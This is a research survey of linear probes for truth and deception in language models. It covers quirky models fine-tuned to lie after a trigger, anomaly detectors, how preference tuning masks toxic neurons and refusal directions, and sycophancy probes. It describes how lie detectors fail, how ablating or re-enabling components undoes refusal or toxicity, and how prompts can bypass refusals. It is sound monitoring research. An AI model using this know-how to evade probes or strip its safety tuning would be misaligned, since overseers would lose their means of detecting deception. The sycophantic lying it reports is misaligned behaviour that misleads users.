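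A probe trained on easy questions may also fail on hard ones, because it can rely on something that accompanies truth only in simple cases. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on simple facts were nearly perfect on such facts from layer 4 onwards, but between layers 4 and 10 they ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards. Probes from the middle layers handled both. Accuracy on easy questions is therefore a poor guide to which layer to use.

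In the original experiments, the best method was logistic regression on the hidden states of contrast pairs. Mallen and colleagues found that this probe recovered 89% of the gap between the model's own answers in Bob's contexts and in Alice's when the test questions were no harder than the training questions. It recovered 75% when trained on easy questions in Alice's contexts and tested on hard ones in Bob's, where its AUROC was 0.79 against a ceiling of 0.87. So the model usually still represented the correct answer when it gave Bob's.

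### Replacing attention with recurrence

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on BTLM 3B, a transformer decoder, and Mamba 2.8B, a recurrent network without attention, like FalconMamba.

Both models were trained to predict the next token on the same corpus, SlimPajama, and both process text from left to right. Paulo and colleagues used LoRA to fine-tune each on eleven of the twelve quirky subjects, leaving out city populations because its easy questions were all true. This comparison comes much closer to isolating architecture than the earlier ones between encoders and decoders, where the training objective also differed.

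The probes read each layer's hidden states (also called the residual stream), which both networks have. The simplest method, difference in means, uses the direction from the average state of false statements to the average state of true ones. Paulo and colleagues also tested two unsupervised methods from Burns and colleagues, CCS and one called clustering here. Clustering uses the direction of greatest variation between paired states. The table shows the average AUROC of probes trained on easy Alice questions and tested on hard Bob questions.

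| Method | Mamba | BTLM |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Logistic regression | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| CCS | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| CCS, trained on all contexts | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Clustering | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Clustering, trained on all contexts | 0.69 | 0.66 |

The recurrent network does slightly better with most methods, but the choice of method matters more than the choice of network. The largest drop comes from training CCS on Alice's and Bob's contexts together, which leaves it close to chance on both. The same change barely affects clustering. On review sentiment, for example, mixing the contexts lowered Mamba's CCS score from 0.98 to 0.51 but its clustering score only from 0.98 to 0.97. The truth was therefore still prominent in the states, but CCS failed to find it.

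The paper's main table probably gives the wrong BTLM score for logistic regression on contrast pairs, the best method in the original study. It lists 0.52, against 0.76 for Mamba, which would change this picture if it were right. The appendix gives BTLM 0.71, which matches the average of the eleven scores listed there. The last of those scores, for squaring, is 0.52, so the main table probably repeats it in place of the average.

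### Subject by subject

The average over eleven subjects hides large differences between them. The next table compares the difference-in-means probe with the models' own answers on hard questions. Paulo and colleagues appear to score those answers against the truth, so a low number under "Bob" means the model learned to answer falsely.

| Subject | Mamba's answers, Alice | Mamba's answers, Bob | Mamba probe, Bob | BTLM's answers, Alice | BTLM's answers, Bob | BTLM probe, Bob |
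|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital cities | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Hemispheres | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Science questions | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Review sentiment | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.97 |
| Sentence implication | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Authors | 0.87 | 0.21 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Addition | 0.81 | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.36 | 0.77 |
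| Subtraction | 0.91 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.64 |
| Multiplication | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Squaring | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

On capital cities and sentence implication, the models answered about as accurately for Bob as for Alice. High probe scores on those subjects are not evidence of hidden knowledge, because the answers had not become false. Authors, addition and subtraction do test for hidden knowledge, because the models' answers there were mostly reversed. Over those three subjects the probe averages 0.74 on Mamba and 0.72 on BTLM, so the true answer was still fairly readable in both networks.

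The probe scored at or near chance on two arithmetic subjects, probably for different reasons. Neither model did well at modular addition even for Alice, so there was little knowledge to find. For squaring, both models answered Alice's questions reasonably well (0.77 and 0.76), but the probe could not tell true from false in Bob's contexts, so it failed to recover knowledge the models could use elsewhere. The opposite happened with multiplication, where the probe was much more accurate than the models' own answers to Alice. It may have picked up a numerical cue that the models compute but don't use, or learned part of the task itself.

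Mamba's small lead also depends heavily on a few subjects. With difference in means, Mamba is ahead on six subjects and BTLM on five, and most of Mamba's average lead comes from the science questions. Without them, Mamba averages 0.77 and BTLM 0.76. With logistic regression, multiplication alone, where Mamba scores 0.83 and BTLM 0.48, accounts for almost half of Mamba's lead.

The science questions in particular may be unreliable. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that more than 99% of the easy statements in their version of this dataset were true and more than 99% of the hard ones were false. If Paulo and colleagues' version had a similar imbalance, its science scores are based on very few examples.

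Changing the architecture had little effect on recoverability, and training a model to answer falsely left the true answer partly readable. The difference-in-means probe recovered about 75% of the gap between the models' answers to Bob and to Alice in Mamba and about 70% in BTLM, compared with 75% in the original study. In the terms used earlier, the knowledge was hidden from the answers, but the experiment can't show whether it had also moved, because Paulo and colleagues fitted their probes after the quirky fine-tuning. A probe fitted to the base model and then frozen might have done worse.

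### Noticing Bob without reading the truth

Both studies also tried to flag Bob's contexts without any examples of them. For each question, the experimenters put the probe's outputs from all layers into one vector x. They then compute the mean μ and covariance Σ of these vectors over easy Alice questions, and score a new question by its distance from them:

d(x) = √[(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)]

The distance is large when the pattern across layers is unusual for a truthful answer. In the original study, this anomaly detector separated hard Bob questions from hard Alice questions with an AUROC of 0.95. In Paulo and colleagues' replication, it scored higher on the transformer, BTLM, than on the recurrent network, Mamba, with every kind of probe. With difference in means, it scored 0.85 on BTLM and 0.82 on Mamba, and with logistic regression, 0.84 and 0.79.

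This is weak evidence that the transformer's knowledge is easier to recover. On modular addition, where the truth probe was near chance, the detector scored 1.00 on BTLM and 0.88 on Mamba. The detector could tell the contexts apart without access to the right answer, probably by using the name.

Johnston and colleagues tested this by using 16 names in Alice's role and 16 in Bob's, instead of one each, and by testing the detector on names that were not in its training data. On Mistral 7B, detection was the same or worse on every dataset except modular addition. Much of the original success therefore seems to have come from recognising a word.

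Their results also differ between two transformer decoders, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A detector using hidden states directly averaged 0.82 on Mistral and 0.74 on Llama. On city populations, where both models had learned to imitate Bob, the average over all detectors was 0.91 for Mistral and 0.49 for Llama. These gaps between two transformers are larger than those between BTLM and Mamba.

EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* reports that Llama's hidden states for Alice and Bob were closer together and that its false answers were less confident. Some of the fine-tuned Llama models never became quirky, but others did and still escaped detection. EleutherAI therefore gave this line of work a lower priority.

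### When recurrence does make a difference

Quirky questions are short, and the model usually answers them from facts or skills stored in its weights. A recurrent network should have more difficulty when the information lies far back in a long text, since it compresses all the text it has processed into a fixed-size state.

*Contextual Representation Flow Across Depth in State-Space and Transformer Architectures* (Hoang, Do and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 21 models. In one task, the prompt contains 35 key-value pairs and asks for the value of one key. A linear probe on the last token's state then predicts which of 11 possible positions that pair held in the list. The models below share a training corpus, the Pile, and a tokenizer. Scores are percentages at each model's best layer.

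| Model | Design | Position of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | Transformer | 99.8 |
| Mamba-2.8B | Recurrent | 70.7 |
| Mamba2-2.7B | Recurrent | 79.8 |
| Mamba2Attn-2.7B | Recurrent with some attention layers | 99.9 |

Across all models, the difference was greatest for pairs in the middle of the list, where probes averaged 88.2% on transformers and 40.7% on recurrent networks. Guessing would give 9.1%. Adding a few attention layers to Mamba2 removed the deficit on this task, which suggests that a lack of attention caused it. Architecture can therefore matter a great deal for information that a model must retrieve from its context, even if it matters little for what the model already knows.

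The part of the network that the probe reads matters too. *Lost in State Space* (2026) probed a much smaller Mamba (130 million parameters) at its final recurrent state instead of its residual stream. The probes learned nothing and always predicted the most common class. Paulo and colleagues found that adding a vector to the recurrent state of their larger Mamba changed the model's behaviour, but their results don't show that a probe could read truth from that state.

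### Larger models and other kinds of false answer

No published study appears to repeat the truth-probe comparison on a larger recurrent network or on a hybrid. The closest later copy of the quirky design, in Liars' Bench, uses only transformers. Liars' Bench is a collection of lies and honest answers from four models. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), fine-tuning taught each model to give wrong answers to true-or-false questions only after a trigger, such as a male first name, an afternoon or evening time, or a formal greeting. Varying the trigger makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising one word.

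Probes have done much worse on Liars' Bench as a whole. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz et al., 2026) reports that standard probes are near chance on most of its seven datasets at a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary answers. But those probes were trained on pairs of honest and deceptive instructions, whereas an addition probe in the quirky experiments is trained on other addition questions. The quirky experiments test transfer from Alice to Bob and from easy to hard questions within a single subject. A working monitor would also need to transfer between subjects and kinds of lie.

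von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, studied something like Bob in models with 27 to 70 billion parameters, using prompts in place of fine-tuning. A prompt might tell the model that it is a staunch flat-earther or a dogmatic Ptolemaic astronomer. Most of the eight existing probes they tried on Llama 3.3 70B separated the persona's false answers from the ordinary assistant's true ones, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. As with the names Alice and Bob, though, a probe could do this by detecting the persona.

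To rule that out, von Klinski and colleagues placed the true and false answers after the same persona prompt. One probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33 and another from 0.86 to 0.44. They suspected that such probes had learned to detect whether an answer follows instructions or is likely in context, since both usually go with truth in training data. They trained a new probe on simple facts, including cases where the instructions demanded the wrong answer, and it scored 0.976. The true answer was readable in a 70-billion-parameter model playing a false role, but several reasonable probes missed it or ranked it below the false one.

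The quirky models may also be an unusually easy case because of how they learn to give false answers. They are still trained to give the right answer whenever Alice appears, which encourages them to keep computing it. Bob's answer may even depend on the right one, as in the example where his rule alters the correct sum. Johnston and colleagues often saw models learn to answer correctly first and only later treat Bob differently, which would be consistent with models computing the false answer from the true one. LoRA also changes the network only slightly, although Mallen and colleagues found that probes recovered only a little less after full fine-tuning.

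The Alice questions do have the advantage of verifying a quirky model's knowledge, since its answers to them show what it can work out, at least in that context. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) warn in *Did you lie?* that many models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they supposedly deny, in which case a probe that fails to find those beliefs has not missed any knowledge.

Training a model to give false answers without a keyword removes both the check that it still knows the truth and the incentive to retain it. For example, synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on invented documents that treat a false claim as fact. According to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), this sometimes implants the false belief, but is less likely to when the claim is implausible. If a probe then classifies the claim as true, it may be correctly detecting the model's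 new belief. So we can't assume that the truth would remain readable in Mamba and BTLM if the false answer were the only useful one throughout training.

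## Base models and their instruction-tuned and preference-tuned versions

Mamba and BTLM were fine-tuned to answer falsely in a short, artificial run, and Paulo and colleagues fitted their probes only after that run. The training that turns a base model into an assistant is longer and has a different aim, and developers often publish both the base model and the tuned one. The two versions share an architecture, a pretraining objective and pretraining text, so only the later training can explain differences between them. Experimenters can also test whether information has moved by fitting a probe on the base model and applying it unchanged to the tuned one.

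### What preference tuning optimises

Preference tuning usually starts from a model that has already had supervised fine-tuning. Call it the reference model. It gives each possible answer y to a prompt x a probability π_ref(y | x). Training adjusts the weights to produce a new model, π, that earns a high reward r(x, y) without drifting far from the reference. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the goal as maximising

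E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the answers y come from the new model. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers. It is zero when the two models agree, and β sets the price of moving away.

For a single prompt, this problem has an exact solution. Define a model

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x). Substituting this for r turns the objective into

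β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Training can't change the first term, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the best possible model is π* itself.

Calculating Z(x) would require a sum over every possible answer. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) avoids this by working with pairs. It assumes that a rater prefers answer y_w to answer y_l with probability σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), which cancels in the subtraction. The loss for one pair is then

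L = −log σ(m), with m = β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)].

Each training step raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a weight of σ(−m). At the start the two models are identical, so m is 0 and the weight is 0.5. When m reaches 2, the weight falls to 0.12, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have little further effect.

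Hidden states appear in neither formula. Suppose the reference model declines a question with probability 0.1, answers "A" with probability 0.6 and answers "B" with probability 0.3. Declining earns a reward of 1, either answer earns 0, and β is 0.2. The best model then declines with probability 0.943, answers "A" with probability 0.038 and answers "B" with probability 0.019. "A" is still twice as likely as "B", because equal rewards multiply both probabilities by the same factor. The model now rarely gives either answer, so its preference for "A" hardly shows in its output, but the training objective does not directly reward removing that preference.

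This is expected but not proven. The solution describes the output of an ideal model, and many different sets of weights could produce that output. Real training also stops short of the optimum and uses a limited set of prompts. The objective also does little to preserve the information. If the model in the example made "A" and "B" equally likely while declining just as often, the objective would fall by less than 0.001. Other changes during training could therefore erase information that the output rarely expresses.

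Rafailov and colleagues want preference tuning to preserve a model's wide knowledge while selecting good behaviour from it. For example, a coding assistant should understand common programming mistakes without making them.

### Where facts take effect

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared base and tuned versions of two decoders, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The tuned versions of each were the developer's finished Instruct model and a separate model with supervised fine-tuning only. They tested the models on simple true and false statements about, for example, which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means or which of two numbers is larger. They also extracted 100 facts from the fine-tuning data and made a false counterpart of each, in case tuning affects the facts it covers differently from other facts.

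They used causal tracing to find where a fact takes effect. They ran the model on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and on a false one that differs only in its subject, "The city of Seattle is in France". They used four worked examples to show the model how to label each statement TRUE or FALSE. They then repeated the false run, replacing the hidden state at one layer and one token with the matching state from the true run. If this pushed the output towards TRUE, that state carried information the model was using. Repeating this for every layer and token maps the states that matter.

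The maps hardly differ between versions. For Llama, the correlation between the base and Instruct maps ranged from 0.981 to 0.998 across all seven datasets, including the one from the fine-tuning data. For the version with only supervised fine-tuning, the correlation with the base map ranged from 0.979 to 0.998. Mistral's maps were nearly as similar, except on one dataset, where the method could not work because the supervised version tended to label false statements TRUE.

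These correlations somewhat overstate how similar the maps are, because two features of the method guarantee a good deal of agreement. In a decoder, the states before the subject are identical in both runs, so replacing them has no effect in any model. Du and colleagues also set the lower half of each map's range to zero before comparing. Even so, the largest difference between the Llama maps on each dataset was only 0.1 to 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

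Two models could also store different representations in the same places. Du and colleagues tested this by moving states between models. States from the base model almost always worked in the tuned model, but states from the tuned model often failed in the base model. They conclude that tuning keeps the old representations usable and adds new ones. A method developed on the base model may therefore work on the tuned version but miss whatever tuning added.

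### Truth probes carried over from the base model

Du and colleagues then built difference-in-means probes, as Paulo and colleagues did. They fitted each probe on five datasets and tested it on a sixth, using one middle layer and the last token. The table compares a probe fitted to the tuned model with a probe fitted to the base model and frozen. Scores are percentage accuracies, and the last row is the unweighted average of the others.

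| Statements tested | Llama supervised, own probe | Llama supervised, base probe | Llama Instruct, own probe | Llama Instruct, base probe | Mistral Instruct, own probe | Mistral Instruct, base probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 | 95.9 | 95.8 |
| Spanish words | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 | 84.1 | 88.8 |
| Inventors | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 | 87.9 | 90.2 |
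| Animal classes | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 | 99.1 | 98.9 |
| Chemical symbols | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 | 79.9 | 84.2 |
| Scientific facts | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 | 76.1 | 76.3 |
| Average | 90.6 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 | 87.2 | 89.0 |

On average, the frozen probe did slightly better than the refitted one in all three tuned models, so the truth direction had not moved far enough to reduce the frozen probe's accuracy on these statements. For Llama, the frozen probe scored 81.1% on the cities statements in the base model and 95.9% in the Instruct version, so tuning had made those statements easier to separate along a direction that already existed.

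Adding the direction to the hidden states also pushes the models' output from FALSE towards TRUE, and subtracting it does the reverse. Du and colleagues scored this effect on a scale where 1 means a complete reversal. On Llama Instruct, the base model's direction averaged 0.78 across the six datasets, and Llama Instruct's own direction averaged 0.76. This shows that the tuned model uses the base model's direction when it has to label a statement true or false, but not that it uses it in every answer.

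Average accuracy can also hide losses. Probes on the base and tuned models could both score 95.9% but fail on different cities, so the tuned model could have lost a few facts and gained others. Finding such losses would require comparing the results for each statement across versions.

### Supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning apart

The supervised and Instruct versions of Llama in this study were trained separately from the same base model, not one after the other. The Allen Institute for AI trained the supervised version on its own data, and Meta trained the Instruct version on different data, using both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The Instruct model's higher score on cities could therefore come from either the data or the preference tuning. The Mistral results don't show which, because probes on its supervised version were close to chance and Du and colleagues dropped it.

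The OLMo models allow a cleaner comparison because the Allen Institute publishes a checkpoint after each training stage. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) fitted new probes to the base, supervised, DPO and final versions of OLMo-3 at 7 and 32 billion parameters. Probe error was lower after post-training at every number of labelled examples. With a million labels, the three post-trained versions were within 0.002 of each other, so supervised fine-tuning produced almost all of the gain. With a thousand labels, DPO reduced the error further in the smaller model, from 0.16 to 0.14, but not in the larger one.

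The same work compared truth probes on base and Instruct versions of Qwen2.5 at seven sizes. With 100,000 labels, the error was lower on the Instruct version at every size, at 0.60 to 0.87 times the error on the base version. But two newer post-trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters had errors of about 0.036, slightly above the 0.032 expected from the trend for base models.

Those probes were all refitted, so they can't show whether directions moved. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) compared, at each stage of OLMo's training, the directions of probes that detect whether a model represents a prompt as a test. The cosine similarity between the supervised, DPO and final versions was at least 0.998, an angle of under 4 degrees. Between the base model and the later versions, it was 0.72 at 7 billion parameters and 0.83 at 32 billion, or about 44 and 34 degrees. Nearly all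 of the rotation therefore happened during supervised fine-tuning, and almost none during the final stage, which includes reinforcement learning on checkable rewards.

A frozen probe can still work after a rotation of 44 degrees, as the two-number example at the start showed. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) similarly found that, in four model families, probes for prompts that a model should refuse kept about the same accuracy when moved from a base model to its instruction-tuned version. The angle between the two models' directions was a poor predictor of whether a probe would transfer. However, the probes were trained on only 450 prompts, and on one of the two test sets they did little better than a classifier that used only the words of the prompt. A probe that mostly detects words will transfer easily, because the words are the same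 for both models.

### The refusal direction does change

Developers have little reason to alter a model's truthfulness on plain facts during tuning, but they do train assistants to refuse harmful requests. Du and colleagues looked for a refusal direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with those of the tuned versions.

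They then tested how each direction affects refusal. Llama Instruct refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from its hidden states reduced this to 1%, removing the supervised version's direction reduced it to 36%, and removing the base model's direction reduced it only to 95%. Adding the model's own direction made it refuse every harmless request, while adding the base model's direction made it refuse only 8% of them.

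Part of this difference may come from the measurement. Du and colleagues chose the token position that worked best for each version of Llama, and all three positions differed. The prompt formats also differed. But in Gemma 2 9B, both directions came from the same layer and position, and removing the base model's direction still lowered refusals only from 98% to 87%.

The smallest model Du and colleagues tested, Qwen 1.5 0.5B, fits the pattern less well. Removing the base model's direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 85% to 13%, close to the 4% reached by removing the tuned model's own direction. The base direction clearly captured much of the mechanism, although Du and colleagues count this as another failure of transfer. Base models sometimes refuse (21% of harmful requests for Llama), so tuning may strengthen or replace an existing mechanism to different degrees in different families.

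### How a tuned model avoids toxic text

Probes show what a model still represents, but not how tuning changed its behaviour. Lee, Bai and colleagues traced that change for toxic language in GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024). They applied DPO directly to the base models, without supervised fine-tuning first, so any effect comes from preference tuning alone. They trained on 24,576 pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations.

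The mechanism involves the feed-forward network in each layer. This network consists of thousands of neurons, each with a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. In GPT-2, a neuron compares its key with the incoming hidden state x and adds a multiple of its value to the result:

output = Σ m_i v_i, with m_i = g(k_i · x),

where g is a function that stays near zero when the match is poor. Lee and colleagues fitted a linear probe for toxicity, which reached 94% accuracy, and looked for value vectors pointing in the same direction. Some of these directly raised the probability of swear words and insults.

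On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, DPO lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors, kept a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version. The toxic vectors were still there but activated less often. Many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to shift the hidden state away from the region that matches the toxic neurons' keys. In Llama 2, where each neuron has an extra gate, the toxic neurons' gates closed after DPO.

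If the components are still in place, researchers should be able to switch them back on. Lee and colleagues enlarged the key vectors of seven toxic neurons in the tuned GPT-2, and its toxicity score returned to 0.458 with no loss of fluency, so the tuning had hidden this capacity without destroying it. Recovery was only partial in Llama 2, where DPO had lowered the score from 0.359 to 0.138 and similar edits raised it to at most 0.244. Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why the changes from tuning are so small and widely spread, but they did not test this by training a model without the penalty.

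Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, dispute part of this account. Switching on a few neurons can restore toxicity even if DPO did not reduce it through those neurons. They therefore took untuned models and set only the toxic neurons to their average activity after DPO. Doing this to the 256 most toxic neurons produced 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral 7B, 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and 2% in Gemma 2 2B.

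In Yang and colleagues' account, DPO slightly changes the activity of all the neurons. Between 52% and 58% of them then contribute less to the toxicity direction and the rest contribute more, with a small net reduction. Changing only the neurons that contribute less matched or came close to DPO in all four models. But Yang and colleagues selected these neurons because their contribution to toxicity had fallen, and they make up more than half of the total. The experiment shows that the effect is widely distributed, but does little to explain why particular neurons changed.

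The two groups agree on the point that matters most for recoverability. Yang and colleagues also found that value vectors barely changed during DPO, with a similarity of 0.99 before and after, and they describe harmful capabilities as thinly masked. The groups' disagreement matters more for building a monitor, because if the toxic neurons account for only 2% of the change in some models, watching those neurons would reveal very little about how tuning suppresses toxicity.

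In *Alignment Is Localized*, Chaudhury (2025) reaches the apparently opposite conclusion that preference tuning acts through a few middle layers. Chaudhury copied hidden states from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct into its base model, one layer at a time, and measured how much this raised the probability of human-preferred answers relative to rejected ones. A sparse regression then identified layer 8 of 16 as the only relevant one.

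This is weak evidence that the change is localised. It comes from one pair of models and 80 pairs of answers, and the paper describes the tuned model as the product of supervised fine-tuning, so preference tuning may not be responsible. Changes in neighbouring layers are usually strongly correlated, and sparse regression tends to pick one of several such variables and drop the others. The coefficient for layer 8 is also negative, so larger changes there went with smaller gains. Replacing a hidden state carries over everything earlier layers have added to it, so a large effect at layer 8 would be compatible with the many small changes that Yang and colleagues describe.

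### Reading information that a model withholds

Toxicity is more a way of writing than a piece of knowledge. In *Linearly Decoding Refused Knowledge in Aligned Language Models*, Shrivastava and Holtzman (2025) studied answers that tuned models decline to give. They asked Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 2 2B and Yi 6B for numbers such as the average IQ of people in an occupation or the share who abuse drugs. The questions covered 222 countries, 939 occupations, 2,282 political leaders and 1,000 invented people. On average, the models refused 63% of the time.

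Many of these numbers have no reliable true value, so the target was the answer the model would give if it didn't refuse. Shrivastava and Holtzman got those answers by using prompts that bypass refusal. Separately, they gave the model the neutral text "This document describes" followed by the name of the country, occupation or person, and recorded the hidden state at the last token. They then tested whether a linear probe could predict the withheld number from that state, which the model had computed without being asked about the number.

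For occupations, the correlation between predicted and actual answers was around 0.7 for most attributes in Gemma 2 9B, and above 0.9 for some. A correlation of 0.7 means the probe accounts for about half the variation. The two smaller models did worse, though many of their correlations were around 0.6. Results were best for countries, where the correlation for average IQ exceeded 0.8 in all the models.

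They also fitted probes to the base models' hidden states and answers, then applied them unchanged to the tuned versions. For many attributes of countries and occupations, these frozen probes predicted the tuned model's withheld answers about as well as probes fitted to the tuned model. The frozen probes often did much worse for political leaders and invented people, but probes fitted to the tuned model also tended to do poorly there. The information seems to have stayed in place for some attributes, but the experiment gives little reason to think the others had a stable representation to begin with.

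Several features of the design may inflate the correlations. Shrivastava and Holtzman report results from the best layer for each attribute, which they chose using the test data. A probe could also predict one attribute from another, for example by estimating an occupation's supposed IQ from its pay, and they ran no control task to rule this out. When they used hidden states from the prompts that bypassed refusal, the correlations usually rose, by more than 0.1 in nearly all cases for one of the two types of prompt. The models may therefore have been constructing part of the answer while processing the prompt.

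To find out whether a model uses these representations, they asked it to compare pairs of countries, occupations or leaders, such as which of two countries has more income inequality. They turned its choices into a ranking by fitting a Bradley–Terry model, the same rule that DPO assumes for human raters, to a sample of 15,000 pairs for each type. For IQ and the percentage of women in an occupation, the rankings from Gemma 2 9B correlated above 0.7 with the probe's predictions.

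That agreement is suggestive, but the comparisons also relied on getting around refusals, so they don't show that withheld information affects ordinary answers. Some of the information wasn't really withheld, either: Gemma 2 9B refused 80% of the questions about IQ but only 10% of those about the percentage of women. A stronger test would be to shift the hidden state along the probe's direction and check whether the model's advice to someone in that occupation changes.

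### Harder cases than plain facts

Most of this evidence suggests that the information survives tuning and is often easier to read afterwards. But the strongest results come from short statements about cities, animals and chemical symbols, in which no other feature competes with truth. The experimenters also gave both versions of the model the same text. Du and colleagues fitted their truth probes to bare statements, and *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* ran its tuned models outside the chat format their users would see.

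Changing the prompt format can matter more than changing the model. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* compared probes fitted to bare statements with probes fitted to the same statements preceded by an instruction to judge whether they were correct. For simple facts, the two kinds of probe found directions almost at right angles, and probes fitted without the instruction did not transfer reliably to prompts that included it. Directions fitted under differently worded instructions were closely aligned. A monitor built on bare statements in a base model would have to transfer across both the tuning and the chat format, but the experiments with matching text test only the tuning.

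Conversations add further complications because a user may insist on a false claim and an assistant trained on human preferences may agree with it (sycophancy). The true answer, the answer that agrees with the user and the expected answer then differ, while in a list of cities they mostly coincide. *Represented but misread* already found signs of problems in some model families at the position where a model forms its answer.

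A model also doesn't necessarily express more of what it represents when those representations become easier to read. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* compared the probe's score on each prompt with whether the model wrote that it was being tested. The correlation never exceeded 0.05 in the OLMo base models or 0.15 in the final models, even though the probe's signal was considerably clearer in the final models. An overseer who relied on the final models' written reasoning would therefore miss most of the variation in the signal a linear probe can read.

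## Sycophancy and the separation of truth directions in chat models

Sycophancy occurs when a model agrees with a user's wrong answer. It is a good test of a truth probe because experimenters can first ask the model the same question neutrally to find out what it would otherwise have answered.

### Kinds of truth and kinds of lying

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a probe trained on one of five kinds of truth works on the others. Definitional statements are true by the meaning of their words ("A triangle has three sides"), empirical ones report facts about the world, logical ones follow by inference, fictional ones hold within a story (Frodo carries the One Ring to Mordor), and ethical ones judge whether an action was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 true and false statements for each of the first four kinds, and the researchers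 removed ambiguous ones by hand. The ethical examples came from an existing collection.

The sycophancy dataset uses science and mathematics questions from MMLU. The experimenters asked the model each question twice, first on its own and then after an invented user biography, such as that of a Stanford physics professor who believes the answer is (D). If the model switched from (A) to (D), they counted the second answer as a sycophantic lie. They paired each lie with an honest example in which the same professor prefers (A) and the model answers (A). The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting agreement. Llama 3.3 70B's sycophancy rate was 8.5%, and it changed its answer less often when its first answer had been confident or correct.

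In a second dataset, called expectation-inverted, Ying and colleagues ask the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and then present true and false statements. The user expects falsehoods, so the researchers count the true statements as lies. They also use three existing tests of deception, on insider trading, deliberate underperformance and role-play.

### What transfers and what does not

The main experiment trained logistic regression probes on hidden states from layer 33 of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, averaged over the tokens of the answer. Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on new examples from its own dataset. Probes also transferred well among the five kinds of truth. A probe trained on definitional truths scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. Transfer failed in the other direction too, with a sycophancy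 probe scoring 0.60 on definitional truths.

The labels in the expectation-inverted dataset are reversed, so a probe that tracked literal truth perfectly would score 0 on it. A score near 0.5 means the probe followed neither literal truth nor the user's expectation. A probe trained on this dataset scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, which means it had partly learned literal truth with the sign flipped to match its labels.

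A single probe trained on all the datasets did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. One linear rule can therefore cover every case, although training on a single kind of truth doesn't find it. That rule can't be a direction for literal truth, because it has to flag true statements when the prompt asks for dishonesty but not in ordinary prompts.

Ying and colleagues conclude that models have truth directions of varying generality. They found these by repeatedly training a probe on all the datasets and deleting its direction from the hidden states. The first general direction was between 85% and 100% accurate on every dataset. After they deleted the shared directions, a new probe trained on one dataset could still separate true from false within it but was mostly near chance on the others.

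It is less clear whether the model uses any of these directions. Shifting Llama 3.1 8B along the narrower ones raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to wrong ones by 0.05 on average, which makes the correct answer only about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. Shifting it along the general direction lowered the relative log-probability by 0.07.

### Measuring the distance between directions

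To compare two probes, Ying and colleagues used a version of cosine similarity that takes account of how much the hidden states vary along each axis. If w_A and w_B are the weights of the two probes and Σ is the covariance of the test states, the measure is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = w_Aᵀ Σ w_B / √[(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A)(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)].

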